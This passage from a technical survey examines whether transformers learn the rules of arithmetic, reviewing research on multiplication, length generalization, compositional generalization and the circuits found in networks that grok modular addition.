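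They also looked for grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data. They continued training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

The high scores inside the range are weaker evidence that GPT-3 learned a rule than they appear. It had trained on 80% of all the problems in the list, so nearly every test problem differed by only one digit from many training problems.

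Dziri and colleagues explain both the success and the failure by proposing that the model matches sub-computations it has memorized. They represented each calculation as a graph of its intermediate results. For 7 × 49, these include 7 × 9 = 63, the carry of 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34. For each intermediate result, they counted how often the chain of steps leading to it appeared in the training data. The chains in problems the model got right appeared significantly more often than those in problems it got wrong.

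Some digits also need no chain at all. The researchers measured how much a few input digits $X$ reveal about an output digit $Y$:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. The value is 1 for the last digit of a product given the last digits of the two factors, and it is also high for the first digit given the first digits. The models learned these patterns, which let them get the first and last digits of an answer right without doing the calculation. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after written steps with at least one mistake.

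This last result is hard to explain if the model derives its answers from its written steps. The counts of matching chains are weaker evidence, since a network that followed the rule imperfectly would also make fewer mistakes on the steps it had practiced most. Dziri and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3 to check. Their experiments also came early in this research. They wrote that they lacked the resources to increase data and training further, and invited groups with more resources to try. Much of the progress on fixed-length multiplication since then has come from networks far smaller than GPT-3.

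### Why the middle digits fail

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, small enough to analyze in detail, from scratch on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplication problems, with all numbers written backwards. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It first learned the last two digits of the product and the leading one, then the third from the right. It never learned the four digits between, even after 60 passes through the data. A 12-layer network scored the same.

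The researchers trained another two-layer network on the same problems with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included written steps, such as the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408, for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. This network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any steps. Two layers are therefore enough to represent a solution at this length, but ordinary training failed to find it, much as it failed with BERT on logic problems.

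To see what the successful network had learned, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the input digits that should affect them. In the failed network, some of these effects were missing. The researchers also used a linear formula to estimate the column total, $t_k$, from the activity inside each network. The estimates were much more accurate for the successful network.

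The attention patterns show how the network combines the partial products. In the first layer, each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel) attends to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product at that position in the text. In the second layer, the heads attend to the positions that hold the products for the current column. To produce the third digit from the right, for instance, they retrieve $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with the earlier products that determine the carry. The failed network did not store and retrieve products this way.

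Bai and colleagues then tested this explanation by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting tokens. The second penalizes the network if the column total cannot be read accurately from two of its attention heads, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. The fix works only for multiplication, as the paper acknowledges, and it requires someone who already knows the rule to supply the column totals.

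### How much the 12-layer result shows

The University of Chicago's news article about this work, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, states that a model trained in the standard way remains stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales". The experiment is too narrow to support this. Bai and colleagues report results for two model sizes, and the larger has only as many layers as the smallest version of GPT-2. They trained both on the same 80,800 problems, about 0.1% of all pairs of four-digit numbers. The result shows that adding layers did not help with this amount of data and this training method, but advocates of scaling propose increasing the data as well.

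Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger models. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Their accuracy on the first and last digits of a product was above 95% regardless of training set size, but it fell to about 10% on the middle digits, the rate expected from random guessing.

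More data alone may not be enough either. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-by-four-digit problems, 12 times as many as Bai and colleagues used. It scored only 1%. Accuracy rose to 89% when they put a space between the digits as a separate token. Almost all the remaining errors in the middle digits were off by one.

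The effect is striking because a space contains no information about the numbers. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the network uses the space before each digit to work out that digit, whereas without spaces the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next. They have not yet separated this explanation from others, such as the extra computation that additional tokens allow. The comparison also rests on a single run without spaces, while three seeds with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

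### Near-perfect multiplication

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, had already reached much higher accuracy with a 12-layer network. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 300,000 multiplication problems with numbers of one to five digits. In the ordinary format, the network solved 8% of four-by-four-digit problems and 1% of five-by-five. Reversing the digits of the product alone raised these scores to 28% and 2%, and padding the numbers with zeros to equal length alone raised them to 73% and 59%. With both changes, the network scored about 100% at every size up to five by five.

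They repeated the experiment with numbers of up to 15 digits, again using 300,000 examples. Accuracy was at least 99% at every size up to 12 by 12 digits. The training set contained only about 1,300 of the nearly $10^{24}$ possible 12-by-12 problems, so the network could not have relied on memorized answers or similar training problems. The published scores are rounded to the nearest percent, so they do not establish that the network was exact.

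Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, separated the effects of depth, format and data on five-by-five-digit problems. A single layer scored 0%. Adding layers alone raised this to 1.6%, and adding layers and reversing the answer raised it to 8.7%. The third change was to include more easy problems, in which the second number has only one digit that can differ from zero. Layers and easy problems together gave 64.9%, and all three changes gave 99.9%. The benefit of extra layers therefore depended heavily on the other two choices, as their results at different depths also show:

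| Layers | Ordinary answers | Reversed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

This is good evidence that parameters matter. A four-layer model nearly solves multiplication with reversed answers, but an experiment that stopped at four layers and used only ordinary answers would have made the task look almost out of reach. Even 99.9% accuracy on a test of one million products leaves around a thousand wrong answers.

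A follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports 80.2% accuracy with written steps alone, and 100% on 10,000 test problems when written steps were combined with more layers and reversed answers. By the rule of three, that perfect score is still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.03%. The follow-up also reports 79.1% for more layers alone. This matches the table's figure for 12 layers, but the earlier paper's other results suggest that the training data for that figure also included extra easy problems.

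Written steps help much less if they leave out the difficult part. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that wrote out partial products but still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, one model got all six partial products right. Its format then required it to add them in one step, and it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269.

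These results narrow down what went wrong for Bai and colleagues. Their training problems already had reversed digits and a fixed length, so format in Shen's sense cannot be the whole explanation. But their training data included no shorter or easier problems, and they trained for much less time. Their two-layer network saw fewer than five million examples, counting repeats, while Shen's saw about 90 million. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

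Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes Bai and colleagues' view that the failure comes from long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on input digits far away in the text. Wei argues that the distance comes from writing the problem in a line. If one arranges the products of all pairs of digits in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can learn it. The two views are largely compatible. A transformer trained on ordinary text still has to handle the distances that text creates, and Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity for multiplication at fixed lengths.

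### The dispute over MathGLM

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to solve the problem with data. They trained MathGLM, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 50 million arithmetic records, each containing one to nine operations. Their paper, *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, reported "almost 100% accuracy" on multi-digit arithmetic.

Marcus replied in *Math is hard* that the paper's own tables show the opposite. On five-digit multiplication, MathGLM scored 85.16%, far above ChatGPT's 5.43% but well below the 100% a calculator would get. A version with 500 million parameters scored 83.45%, so quadrupling the parameters removed only about a tenth of the errors. Accuracy also declined steadily as the numbers got longer. Marcus thinks these results support his view that language models generalize by similarity.

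Size appears to help more in the broader results published with the project's code. There, *Official Pytorch Implementation for MathGLM* lists arithmetic accuracy of 61.21% for 10 million parameters, 70.28% for 100 million, 89.57% for 500 million and 93.03% for 2 billion. Accuracy improves steadily, but slowly if the goal is to eliminate errors. If the error rate kept falling at the average pace across these four models, reaching 99.9% accuracy would take roughly a quadrillion parameters. This crude extrapolation assumes that only size changes.

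Marcus is right that these scores do not justify the title. His conclusion that transformers cannot master multiplication however much data they get is harder to defend, because Shen and colleagues reached about 100% on five-digit multiplication with a sixteenth of MathGLM's parameters and less than a hundredth of its examples. MathGLM also had to learn division, decimals and fractions, but its 85% cannot be the limit for transformers in general. Bai and colleagues also cite MathGLM as evidence that scale does not help, but the 95% accuracy they give for it, though imperfect, is far above the 1% that their own networks reached.

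The decline with length could also have more than one explanation. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products, and multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64. A network that followed the right procedure but made an error on 0.64% of these steps would get 85% of five-digit problems right and only 66% of eight-digit ones. A model that relied on similarity to its training examples should do badly wherever those examples are sparse. Shen's network does not fit this second explanation well, since it stayed at 99% or above on 12-digit problems after training on very few of them. However, its accuracy fell to 84% on 15-digit problems, the longest it had trained on.

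## Whether the rule carries over to longer inputs and new combinations

The near-perfect multiplication scores came from problems no longer than those in training. Longer problems are a harder test because several shortcuts that work within the training range fail on them, while the schoolbook rule still works. A table of stored answers has no entries for longer problems, and a procedure that reads the second number from a fixed place in the text fails when the first number is longer than usual.

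Passing this test proves nothing about longer inputs, and a network that passes can still fail within the tested lengths. The Neural GPU made no errors on random 2,000-bit sums but could not handle long carries. It would help to know what length of training examples is enough to determine the rule. Papazov and colleagues proved that no procedure can always calculate such a length for step-by-step programs, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved a similar result for transformers with as few as two layers.

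Their proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Each program corresponds to a transformer, and vice versa. Suppose a learner knows that the rule is some program $P$ of size at most $c$. To rule out every other candidate $Q$, it may need examples as long as

$$f(c) = \max_{P,Q}\; \min\{\,|w| : P(w) \neq Q(w)\,\}$$

where the maximum covers all pairs of programs up to that size that ever disagree, and $|w|$ is the length of an input on which they do. For any polynomial equation, one can write a two-layer program that accepts an input only if the counts of its letters solve the equation, and that accepts at least one input for every solution. If $f$ had a computable upper bound, a computer could try all inputs up to that length and find out whether the equation has a whole-number solution. But the mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich proved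 that no algorithm can do this for all equations, so no such bound exists.

Real transformers store numbers with fixed precision, which makes the task easier. For them, Yang and colleagues prove that $f$ grows at most exponentially with program size, although some pairs of programs require exponentially long examples. This could be a drawback of scaling, because a learner that considers larger programs may need much longer examples to rule out the wrong ones. A learner that favors short programs would avoid much of this problem.

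### Early results on size and architecture

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues tested whether size alone would help with longer inputs. They fine-tuned four versions of a Google language model, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on two tasks. One was parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The other was following a short program in which each line sets a true-or-false variable from earlier variables. The parity strings had 10 to 21 bits in training and up to 40 in testing.

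All four models were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer inputs. The largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest but did hardly any better on them. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from 2021, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers. But models trained on 30-digit sums could add 60-digit numbers.

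A further experiment helps explain the failure on parity. Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, which was between 10 and 20 in training. The models were perfect within that range but no better than guessing outside it, even though the length had not changed. The researchers infer that the models count all the ones at once and compare the total with learned thresholds. This method works only for totals seen in training, whereas switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1 works for any string.

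Fine-tuning on written steps did not fix the models' poor accuracy on longer problems. Accuracy improved greatly when the prompt contained a few worked examples with their steps, and larger models did better with this method. The study is therefore evidence against scaling under ordinary fine-tuning, but not against scaling in general.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared architectures instead of sizes. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, by the kind of memory needed to process them. The lowest class needs a fixed amount of memory. The next needs a stack, which gives access only to the last item stored, and the one above that needs a tape that can be read at any point. The researchers trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on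 inputs of 41 to 500.

The table shows some of their results. Each score is the average share of output symbols that were correct, for the best of ten seeds. Guessing would score 50%, or 20% for sorting. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. An LSTM is a recurrent network that can also count.

| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape | Transformer |
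|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Reversing a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Duplicating a string | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Binary addition | 50.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Sorting | 27.9% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 91.9% |

A network's type of memory predicted its success fairly well, and more training data did not make up for the wrong type. Delétang and colleagues suggested that this might set hard limits on what scaling can achieve. They also noted that failing to find good parameters does not show that none exist. The transformers in these experiments had to produce the whole answer without reading back any of their own output, so the results are weaker evidence about language models that write one token at a time.

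### The RASP-L conjecture

Transformers do extend some tasks to longer inputs without special help. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, for example, the model should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then an end marker. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. It can choose every token with the same short procedure:

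1. Find the start number and the end number in the prompt.
2. If the answer is still empty, write the start number.
3. If the last number written is the end number, write the end marker.
4. Otherwise, write the number that is one larger than the last.

No step depends on the length of the sequence, and each uses operations well suited to a transformer. Attention can find the two numbers and the last token, and the rest of a layer can turn one number into the next.

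RASP is a programming language built from such operations. Its programs cannot contain loops, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues defined a narrower version, RASP-L, which leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. For instance, a program can compare two positions in the text or move to the next one, but it cannot calculate the midpoint of the input. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

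- A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The third condition rules out shortcuts. When every training sequence had the same length, the counting model did not generalize to other lengths at all.

Copying a string is easier when all its symbols are different, because the model can find the symbol it has just written in the original and copy the one after it. If symbols repeat, that symbol may appear in several places, so the model has to keep track of exact positions. As the conjecture predicts, models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, but models failed to generalize when the strings contained only two kinds of symbol. Addition and parity have no short RASP-L program in their usual formats,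 and accuracy on them was at chance for inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

The researchers then changed the format of addition so that a short program could do it. They put a letter before each digit to mark its column, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and wrote the answer backwards as b1a9. With these index hints, the model can find the two digits it needs by matching letters. They tested the models on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry. Most of the 20 runs solved these sums perfectly once the training numbers were longer than 40 digits. With answers in the usual order, the models failed on carries longer than those in training until the researchers balanced the training data by carry length.

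These successes are good evidence for the conjecture because researchers used it to choose the changes in advance. It is still imprecise, since it sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, and failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. According to Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of it for C-RASP, but the proof applies only to an idealized learner and sets no limit on how much training that learner needs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues do not expect real training to produce perfect accuracy at every length.

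None of the three conditions involves the number of parameters. If the conjecture is right, a network only needs to be large enough to implement the program, and more data helps mainly by ruling out shorter programs that are wrong.

### Position encodings, formats and luck

A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens, which a position encoding provides. One common method gives each position its own list of trained numbers, but training never adjusts the lists for positions beyond the longest example. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, had the most success with an encoding called FIRE. It adds a term to the attention score between a token at position $i$ and an earlier one at position $j$:

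$$b(i,j) = f_\theta\!\left(\frac{\log(c\,(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\,\max\{L,i\}+1)}\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a small trained network, and $c$ and $L$ are trained positive numbers. The distance $i-j$ is never larger than $i$, so the fraction passed to $f_\theta$ stays between 0 and 1 however long the text is.

One study combined the FIRE position encoding with reversed answers, index hints and randomized positions, which number the tokens in increasing order with gaps so that training includes large position numbers. In the best of ten runs, a 25-million-parameter network trained on sums of up to 40 digits solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. Longer training examples helped disproportionately. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer sums, while those trained on up to 20 digits generalized to 25 and those trained on up to 30 generalized to 45.

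Every encoding the researchers tried failed without index hints. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) also notes that ordinary transformers struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers without them. The researchers used only 102 different symbols as hints. A number with more digits would need repeated or unfamiliar labels, so this model could not be expected to add numbers of every length.

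All ten runs were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, and the average run was much less reliable than the best one. The researchers also combined three random starting points with five orders of the training data, and found that both the starting point and the order made a large difference. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

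Some later work still judges success by the best run. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which compares theoretical predictions with trained models, trains on sizes 8 to 32 and counts a task as solved if one seed exceeds 90% at every size up to 256.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Increasing the network from 25 million to 268 million parameters improved results with two position encodings and worsened them with two others, including FIRE. A network with only 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than the largest one. One with 2 million parameters got worse as the sums grew longer, which suggests that it was too small. Results varied widely between runs, and most experiments had only five runs, so these comparisons cannot rule out a moderate benefit from size, but they show that a tenfold increase did not make generalization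 reliable.

### How the share of exact solutions shrinks with length

Runs that are equally good on short inputs could differ on long ones if few of the parameter settings that solve the short inputs also solve the long ones. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate how quickly the exact solutions become rarer. They consider a one-layer transformer with $D$ parameters, each between $-B$ and $B$. If $S_n$ is the set of settings that give the right answer on every input of length $n$, the exact-solution volume is

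$$V(n) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(S_n \cap [-B,B]^D\big)}{(2B)^D}$$

This is the probability that randomly chosen parameters solve the task exactly at that length. The researchers compared it with the accuracy of trained networks, using 20 seeds per task. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 51 symbols and tested them on inputs about ten times as long. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | How the volume changes with length $n$ | Accuracy at about 10 times the training length |
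|---|---|---|
| Give the first symbol | Stays roughly constant | 100% |
| Decide whether ones outnumber zeros | Shrinks as $1/(n \log n)$ | 82.6% |
| Give the symbol at a stated position | Shrinks as $1/n^3$ | 59.6% |
| Parity | Zero once $n > h+1$ | Not tested |

In the last row, $h$ is the number of hidden units in the part of the network that follows attention. The answer to a parity problem changes with every additional 1, and a fixed number of units can produce only a limited number of changes. Each added unit raises the limit on input length by at most one symbol. A wider network of this kind might solve longer parity problems, but no finite width is enough for all of them.

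The third task, which they call INDEX, is different because the network can represent a solution for every length. To give the symbol at position $k$, the attention score $g_j$ has to be highest at $j = k$. The difference between that score and the score $\Delta$ places away is

$$g_{k+\Delta} - g_k = \Delta\,(2\chi k^2 + \ell k + \phi) + \Delta^2\,(\chi k + \delta)$$

where $\chi$, $\ell$, $\phi$ and $\delta$ are combinations of the network's parameters. This difference should be negative for every other position. In a perfect solution, $\chi$ and $\ell$ can both be zero. A small error in $\chi$ does little harm at position 5, but the factor $k^2$ makes its effect 10,000 times as large at position 500. For inputs of length $n$, $\chi$ has to be within about $1/n^2$ of zero and $\ell$ within about $1/n$. Multiplying these two margins gives the rate of $1/n^3$. At that rate, the volume at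 length 511 is only about a thousandth of the volume at length 51, and training on short inputs puts no pressure on the parameters to be that precise.

Zhu and Chiang then changed the network to remove the faster-growing error. The error came from a part of the calculation, $v = ak$, that grows with the position $k$. In the term where this growth did the damage, they replaced $v$ with

$$F(v) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{1+\lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

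which always has a size below 1. With this normalization, the volume shrinks only as $1/n$, and average accuracy at length 511 rose from 60% to 85%. Both versions had the same number of parameters, seeds and training examples, so the change in design is the likely cause. An accuracy of 85% is still far from an exact solution.

Volume does not always predict accuracy. When the researchers added a wave-shaped position encoding to the second task, the volume shrank much faster, as $1/(n^3 \log n)$, yet accuracy was 87.5%, slightly higher than before. Training may favor a region where exact solutions are common, since it does not pick parameters at random. The study covers only one-layer networks whose width stays fixed as the inputs get longer. Gwern's argument that a larger network contains more candidate solutions would be stronger if exact solutions also made up a larger share of its settings,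 or if training favored them more.

### A size threshold for bracketed expressions

In one recent experiment, accuracy on longer inputs improved sharply with network size. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained four transformers to decide whether a sequence of symbols is a legal arithmetic expression, such as id + id * (id), where "id" stands for any variable. The training sequences had up to 12 symbols, and all four networks made no errors at those lengths. Accuracy fell almost to chance by length 50 for the networks with 9,121, 23,057 and 58,401 parameters. The largest network, with 165,953 parameters, made no errors at any tested length up to 1,000.

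This looks like the abrupt change that Gwern predicted, but the evidence is limited. There were only four configurations, the smallest also had one layer instead of two, and Wei doesn't report how many seeds were used for the transformers. If results depend on the seed as much as they did for addition, one success and three failures could partly reflect luck. Each test length had 200 sequences, so by the rule of three a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%.

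The long tests were also easier than their length suggests, because all the legal expressions in them were flat, meaning they had no brackets. To recognize a flat expression as legal, a network only has to check that variables and operators alternate. The same network that scored 100% at length 1,000 scored 0% on ((id)), which has five symbols. It had therefore learned a pattern that works for long flat expressions, but not the rule for brackets.

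Wei attributes this failure to the training data, because short random expressions rarely contain nested brackets. After Wei added more expressions with nested brackets, a network of the same size could handle brackets up to seven levels deep, but its accuracy on flat expressions of 1,000 symbols dropped to 75%. Wei did not test whether a still larger transformer could handle both deep nesting and long flat expressions.

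The threshold also applies only to this design and training method. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed for such problems that needs just 280 trainable parameters to evaluate fully bracketed true-or-false expressions of any length.

### New combinations of known parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection was more about new combinations of familiar parts than about longer inputs. Researchers call the ability to handle such combinations compositional generalization. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that scaling can produce it.

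They generated families of artificial tasks from a set of $M$ modules. Each module is a table of numbers $\Theta_k$, and each task combines up to $K$ of them:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big)$$

The values $z_k$ determine which modules the task uses and how strongly, $\Omega$ is a table shared by all tasks, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 16 modules and at most three per task, there are 696 possible combinations, not counting differences in strength. The researchers trained an ordinary fully connected network on some of the combinations and tested it on the rest. The network received the input $x$ and a description of the task and had to produce the output.

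Larger networks did better on unseen combinations if they had enough training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for success also grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. This fits the argument that networks prefer a compact rule to a table. A table of all the tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules per task, while Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons proportional to

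$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. They do not prove that training will find this solution.

The formula also shows that the result concerns approximate learning, since an error of zero would need infinitely many neurons in this construction. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its size makes the first term ten times as large. In the experiments, the researchers counted a network as successful if its $R^2$ on unseen combinations was above 0.95. This measure is 1 for a perfect match, so a network could pass with errors that amount to nearly 5% of the variation in the outputs. Averaged over three seeds, $R^2$ rounded to 1.00 with three simple ways of describing the task and was between 0.95 and 0.98 with three more complicated ones.

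Success also depended on which combinations were in the training data. Each module has to appear in at least some tasks, and the modules must not fall into groups that never appear together. If they do, different sets of modules can produce the same training data but different results on the missing combinations, so no learner could tell from the data which set is right. György and colleagues described this problem, and a larger network does not solve it. Accuracy also dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

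Lee and colleagues ran a small test of the same kind by training a network on addition problems with no 5s in the last place. Seeing 5s in other places was not enough for the network to handle them in the last place, although a larger network trained on more varied data might have done better.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognize two properties of an object in an image, such as its color and shape, and tested them on pairs of properties missing from the training set. More images of the same pairs did not help, even though the researchers chose the version of each network with the best test score, which should have made success easier. Adding more colors, shapes and pairs did help. They also tested large image models that others had trained, and these did better than chance on new pairs but were not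 perfect.

In both studies, scaling works when it adds new combinations. Researchers can easily add them for artificial tasks and arithmetic, where they can list the parts and generate examples of each. In ordinary text and images, as Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the full set of parts, so developers cannot check whether the training data cover them. Even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", rarely or never occur.

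## What trained networks compute inside

A network that relies on a good shortcut can often score as well on tests as one that follows a rule, so some researchers study the calculations inside the network. They look for a circuit, meaning the components that carry out a particular task, and try to work out what each component computes. To check their explanation, they can ablate a component, which means switching it off or replacing its activity with an average, and see whether accuracy drops. Bai and colleagues used similar methods on multiplication. Researchers studying other tasks have found several kinds of solution that lie between a table of stored answers and the schoolbook rule.

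### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a case of grokking in detail. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

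Each number was a single token, so the network had no digits or carries to work with. Instead, it learned to place the numbers around a circle. If the 113 numbers are evenly spaced, each step is about 3.19 degrees, which puts 100 at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. These angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is more than a full turn. Dropping the full turn subtracts 113 from the sum of 150 and leaves 117.9 degrees, the position of 37.

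The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. Let $p = 113$. The angles for the inputs $a$ and $b$ are $\alpha = 2\pi ka/p$ and $\beta = 2\pi kb/p$, where the whole number $k$ is called the frequency and sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The network can then add two angles by multiplying their cosines and sines:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

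$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The output layer uses a similar identity to score each possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = 2\pi kc/p$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

The angle $\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ equals $k(a+b-c)/p$ turns. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so the cosine of this angle is 1 only when $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of $p$. Because $p$ is prime and $k$ is smaller than $p$, this requires $a+b-c$ to be a multiple of $p$, which is true only for the correct answer.

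One frequency would be enough if the calculation were exact, but some wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total is clearly lower than the right answer's.

Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else from the outputs lowered it by 70%. These results are stronger evidence of a rule than a test score, because the formula gives the right answer for every pair. The rule is narrow, though, because its angles are tied to 113 particular tokens, and the circuit could not add larger numbers or use a different modulus.

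### Why the circuit replaces memorized answers

Once they knew which frequencies mattered, the researchers could measure how much the network relied on the circuit at each point in training. The network memorized its training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on new pairs hardly changed. The memorized answers then faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only at this stage. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorized solution, which adds noise to the circuit's answers until training removes it.

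The change depended on weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Memorization and the circuit both fit the training pairs, but the circuit does so with smaller parameters, so weight decay favors it. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and without weight decay or some similar restraint they did not grok at all. Nanda and colleagues cite Thilak and colleagues, who argue that grokking can happen without an explicit restraint.

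This differs from Gwern's explanation, in which memorization fails because there is too much data for the network to store. A full table of answers here takes about 87,000 bits, which would fill only about 24,000 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter reported for GPT-type models. The network had roughly 225,000 parameters, so it probably had room to memorize every pair, but it still switched to the circuit. Training can therefore replace a memorized solution with a general one even in a network that is large for its task, provided that training penalizes the memorized solution.

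With enough training data, the delay disappears, and the network improves on training pairs and new pairs together. This is probably because memorization becomes more complex with each additional pair, while the circuit stays the same. The amount of data needed would then be the amount at which the circuit becomes simpler than memorization, which depends on the task and the training settings. Nanda and colleagues do not calculate this amount, and they say they cannot yet predict when the transition will happen.

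According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could lead a network to solve the same task with a different circuit, which they named Pizza to distinguish it from the first, Clock. So even when a small network has clearly learned a general method, we can't tell which one from its accuracy.

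### Imitating a step-by-step machine

Many rules work through their input one symbol at a time. A finite automaton is a simple machine of this kind. It has a fixed set of states, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the next symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols, $\sigma_t$ is the latest symbol, and $\delta$ is the rule for moving between states. An automaton for parity has two states, odd and even, and switches between them at every 1. A transformer that copied this procedure directly would need one layer per symbol, so 100 layers for 100 symbols.

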